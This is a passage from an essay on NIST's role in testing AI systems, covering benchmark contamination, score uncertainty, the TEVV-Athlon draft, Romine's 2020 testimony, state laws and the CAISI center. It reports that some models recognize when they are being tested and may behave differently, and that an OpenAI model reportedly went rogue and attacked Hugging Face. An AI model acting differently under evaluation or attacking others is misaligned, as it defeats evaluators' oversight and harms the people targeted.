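Language models have made several of these difficulties worse. They learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include the questions later used to test them. In response, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. Like NIST's face recognition program, it has developers volunteer their models for testing on unseen data. NIST keeps the data in a sealed-off environment to reduce the risk that models are trained on it (NIST, 2026). The program began with three tasks, and NIST says that developers will be able to compare their models with others on the same data and measures.

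Scores also look more exact than they are. In a 2026 report that NIST published, Keller and colleagues proposed a better way to estimate their uncertainty, using a statistical method called a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple model of this type, each AI system has an ability *a*, each question has a difficulty *d*, and the chance *p* of a right answer follows from the difference between them:

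log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and about 88% when ability is 2 units higher. By estimating both, an evaluator can judge whether a model's lead reflects greater ability or a lucky set of questions. NIST illustrated the method with 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks, and reported that in many cases it estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. This is good metrology, but it cannot show that a benchmark measures the right thing. The benefits agency would learn very little about a model's performance on food assistance from a precise score on science questions.

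Tests can also stop giving reliable results for the most capable models, as METR found when its software tasks were too short for Claude Mythos Preview. Some recent models also produce text partway through a test saying that they are being tested. A shop scale treats an inspector's weights the same way it treats apples, but a language model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, so a good result may be misleading. Counting the remarks about testing would miss any cases where a model recognizes a test without mentioning it.

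The benefits agency can partly address this by copying real questions, including their spelling mistakes, and by continuing to check live conversations after launch. This remedy helps much less when the behavior is an attack on a computer network, because evaluators want to discover it before it happens to a real target. The more artificial they make the test for safety, the easier the test may be to recognize.

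NIST has tried to test AI systems in conditions closer to real use. In a pilot evaluation that NIST (2025) described, staff combined ordinary model tests with field testing and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Experts judged the results, and people who had used the systems reported their impressions. NIST saw great promise in combining these kinds of evidence, but this was a pilot, and anyone summarizing the results must still decide how much each kind should count.

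The agency has been cautious about standardizing any of this. In an outline for a proposed international standard on AI testing, NIST said methods were changing so much that it did not expect the draft to prescribe particular ones. It was similarly cautious in August 2026, when its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* presented a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organization's own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, the checks that the AI RMF calls for. Each assessment consists of "events" and "tools," which produce data on "blocks," the parts that relate to what the organization wants to measure. Public comments on the TEVV-Athlon draft closed on October 6.

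For the benefits agency, an event might be an afternoon when volunteers pose as applicants. A tool might be the form caseworkers use to grade the chatbot's answers, and a block might hold data on how often the chatbot discourages eligible people. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasted this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests."

Tailoring addresses the complaint that laboratory scores ignore context, but it removes the common test that made NIST's face recognition results useful to buyers. If two state agencies each designed a TEVV-Athlon, they could learn a good deal about their own chatbots, but neither could safely use the other's results to choose a supplier unless they had agreed on the same questions and grading.

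## Can NIST inform policy without making it?

The AI RMF leaves the acceptable error rate to whoever runs the system, and Romine left the acceptable uses of face recognition to lawmakers. At the hearing of January 15, 2020, some lawmakers who wanted more from him asked about encryption, public housing and government-wide policy, and each time he answered that the decision was not NIST's to make. His position depends on others making those decisions and letting NIST measure without interference.

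### What Romine told Congress

Representative James Comer asked whether NIST was the right agency to develop government-wide policy. "I don't think so, sir," Romine told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform. He said NIST's only role was to supply the science behind sound decisions as a neutral, expert body, and that it would support policymakers with data, "but not with policy proclamations."

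He gave a similar answer on particular cases. Representative Stephen Lynch asked how the country could benefit from face data and still protect the people it came from. Romine said that such policy decisions were outside NIST's purview, and Lynch soon gave up and asked Whittaker instead. Tlaib feared that companies were using her constituents as a testing ground for face recognition as a replacement for key fobs. Romine replied that NIST tested algorithms so that others could judge which uses were appropriate.

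When Kelly asked about auditing, Romine said that NIST saw its tests more as a source of "actionable information" than as audits. An audit checks somebody against a requirement, and NIST had not set one. Lawmakers could use the results to decide whether to regulate, in what way and in what context, and buyers could use them to choose a product.

Comer also asked how a technical standard differs from a policy standard. In Romine's terms, NIST can define false positives and specify how to count them. A rule that no police force may buy software with more than one false positive in 100,000 comparisons would be policy, even though it relies on NIST's definition.

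The distinction is sound, but it understates how active NIST was. Romine told Comer that the right measurements had not existed, and that NIST had spent 20 years developing them with the technical community. Its decision to report errors by race, sex and age gave Congress much of the material for that day's hearing. If NIST had published only overall accuracy, lawmakers would have had far less evidence of unequal treatment.

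### Partnership on a small budget

In his January 2020 interview with NIST, Romine said people often asked him how anyone could influence a "multitrillion-dollar industry" on a budget of $150 million. He said it would be impossible if his staff worked alone in their offices, but they worked in partnership with companies, which trusted them and were "thrilled when we show up."

NIST's own blog is not the best source on whether companies are thrilled to see the agency, but Parker, who spoke for the security industry at the hearing, partly supported Romine. He said that biometrics companies had for decades given NIST their technology, let it publish the results, and competed for the best scores.

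Companies might have been less willing to submit prototypes to NIST if it could fine them. A company risks little by giving an unfinished prototype to an agency with no power over it. If a bad result could lead to a ban, the company's lawyers would want to send only the safest version, or nothing.

By staying out of policy, NIST also helped people with opposing aims trust the same numbers. Whittaker wanted to halt face recognition in sensitive areas, while Castro and Parker opposed moratoriums, yet all three cited NIST's December study. Citing it would have been harder if NIST had already recommended a ban or argued against one.

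Speed is a weaker argument for the arrangement. NIST can add a measurement without waiting for Congress to pass a law, but the AI RMF still took 18 months from start to publication.

Because NIST relies on partnership, a company can refuse to take part. Amazon still had not submitted Rekognition after months of discussion, and Romine could only keep talking. His method works well when buyers read the rankings and developers want to be near the top, but badly when a company can sell its product without a ranking.

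### When a test is the only check

Whittaker called standards and audits "a wonderful step in the right direction," but she objected to making weak or narrow ones the condition for deploying a system. A company could then call its product safe and fair without considering how customers would use it or what the people affected by it thought. She told the committee that if such standards were "the sole check," they could "mask harm instead of preventing it."

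She described tenants in Brooklyn whose landlord planned to replace their keys with face recognition. They raised racial bias, which NIST can measure. They also feared that the landlord would use the system to harass and evict them, and more accurate software would make that easier. Representative Mark Meadows, a conservative Republican, had a similar concern about the government. He worried less that software would misidentify Gomez than that it would "properly identify Mr. Gomez" and somebody would misuse the result.

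Romine could have accepted almost all of this, since he never claimed that a good score made a use acceptable. But his position has no answer for cases in which lawmakers have the data and still do not decide. Maloney opened the hearing by saying that face recognition was completely unregulated at the federal level, and she promised legislation "in the very near future." A voluntary test was therefore already nearly the only federal check specific to the technology. St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that in September 2026 Congress was still debating how to regulate AI in general, with no vote expected soon.

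Leong suggested that lawmakers could act without regulating the whole market by having the government buy only systems that NIST had evaluated, or that another objective tester had ranked by a transparent method. This would have given Amazon a much better reason to submit its software. But requiring a NIST evaluation alone would not have ruled out poor systems, since NIST had also evaluated the worst algorithms in the December study.

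Somebody would still have to set a pass mark. Castro suggested that the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, should write performance standards covering accuracy and error rates. This fits Romine's division of labor, because NIST would do the measuring and the buyer would set the pass mark. Meadows had asked whether it should be 95% or 100%. NIST could tell him how many errors to expect at a given accuracy, but it could not decide how many innocent people the police may question to catch one guilty person.

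If a purchasing rule tied contracts to the scores, NIST's choice of photos and error measures would also help decide which companies got paid, and the losers would challenge those choices. A product could pass and then fail because of a badly placed camera, since NIST tested only the algorithm. Leong's proposal is still better than buying untested software, but NIST would find it harder to describe its results as mere information.

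### How voluntary guidance gains legal force

Legislators can give a voluntary guide legal weight by rewarding companies that follow it, as Colorado and Texas have done with NIST's work. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, as passed in 2024, addressed AI discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending. It gave a defense to a company that found and fixed its own violation and followed the latest version of the AI RMF or a comparable framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a company that finds a violation through internal review and substantially follows NIST's companion guide on generative AI or another recognized framework.

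Neither law made NIST's guidance compulsory, but each gave companies a legal reason to consult it. A legislature can change or remove such a defense. Colorado postponed its law in 2025, before it had taken effect, so a company hoping to rely on the defense there would need to check the current text.

These state laws also face opposition in Washington. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) called an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" created by differing state laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a bipartisan pair of House members proposed in June 2026 to override state AI laws for three years and write existing federal AI programs into law. Depending on its final wording,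 such a law could make NIST's testing work permanent while suspending the state laws that give the agency's guidance legal force.

Federal purchasing rules differ from what Leong had in mind. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, but set no general pass mark. In July 2025, Trump signed an order to stop the government from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas," in the words of the White House. Such bias is much harder to measure than a false match, because people who disagree about politics will also disagree about which answers are biased. Whoever writes the test for that order will have to settle some of those disagreements, which Romine would presumably have called making policy.

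### Who decides what NIST measures?

The administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the work and drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to a hearing document from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026). The plan included an instruction for NIST to revise the AI RMF by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

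It is unclear how far NIST has carried this out. The deletions would not remove the framework's advice on harmful bias, so the benefits agency would still have reason to compare its chatbot's errors in English and Spanish. But they would alter a text that NIST had negotiated in public. And because Colorado and Texas referred to the latest version of NIST's guidance in their laws, a revision ordered in Washington could change what a company must follow to claim the defense, without a vote in either state.

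Congress also argues over what NIST should study. In June 2026, the House science committee approved a bill to improve how data centers measure their energy and water use. Representative Luz Rivas had planned an amendment to help NIST understand data centers' effects on nearby communities. She said the majority threatened to withdraw the whole bill if she offered it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, replied that he encouraged robust debate but that nobody should assume the committee would take up an idea just because a member offered it. The disagreement was over whether NIST should study the effects on communities, not over how to measure energy and water use.

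Executive Order 14434, the September 2026 order on "super intelligence", changed NIST's vocabulary more directly. It covers websites, reports and policy documents but does not change existing laws, regulations or contracts, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The order keeps AI's legal definition, so even a chatbot that answers questions about food assistance now counts as super intelligence.

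The order to call AI "superintelligence," or "SI," does not change any test result, but it makes NIST's work harder to follow. On its renamed division's page, NIST now describes the measurement of "SI" under a heading about "Trustworthy AI." Wiley Rein warned that federal language could diverge from the terms in state laws and international standards. This matters more to NIST than to most agencies, because a standard depends on people using the same word for the same thing. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, although Trump had called people who avoid the new term "the enemy."

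### The center that tests advanced models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Officials said the change reflected a shift toward innovation and standards, MeriTalk reported from a January 2026 hearing. At the hearing, Obernolte said many of the center's functions had stayed the same and described its evaluations as essential to "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators," meaning the agencies that oversee particular industries. This extends Romine's division of labor to models far more capable than any he discussed in 2020.

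The testing is still voluntary. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). A company that declines would be in much the same position as Amazon in 2020, but its product could do more damage.

Later that month, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law. The bill, H.R. 9363, would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials. It would also prohibit the center from regulating, making rules or enforcing them, according to a committee statement. If it became law, the limits Romine described to Comer as NIST's practice would legally bind the center.

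Lawmakers from both parties think the center needs more money, but they have not agreed on an amount. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

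If each specialist cost $500,000 a year in pay, computing and overhead, $10 million would support 20 of them, $20 million 40, and $100 million 200. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the center could use more resources, partly because the experts it needs can easily earn more at private companies. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that OpenAI had disclosed that week that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that Obernolte cited the incident as proof of the center's urgency.

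The center's director, Chris Fall, also resigned that month after three months in the job, and Raman, who was already running NIST, took over as acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The work has continued. On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift," the extra ability that people gain from using a model. The notice came from "NIST CAISSI," which is presumably the same center as CAISI.
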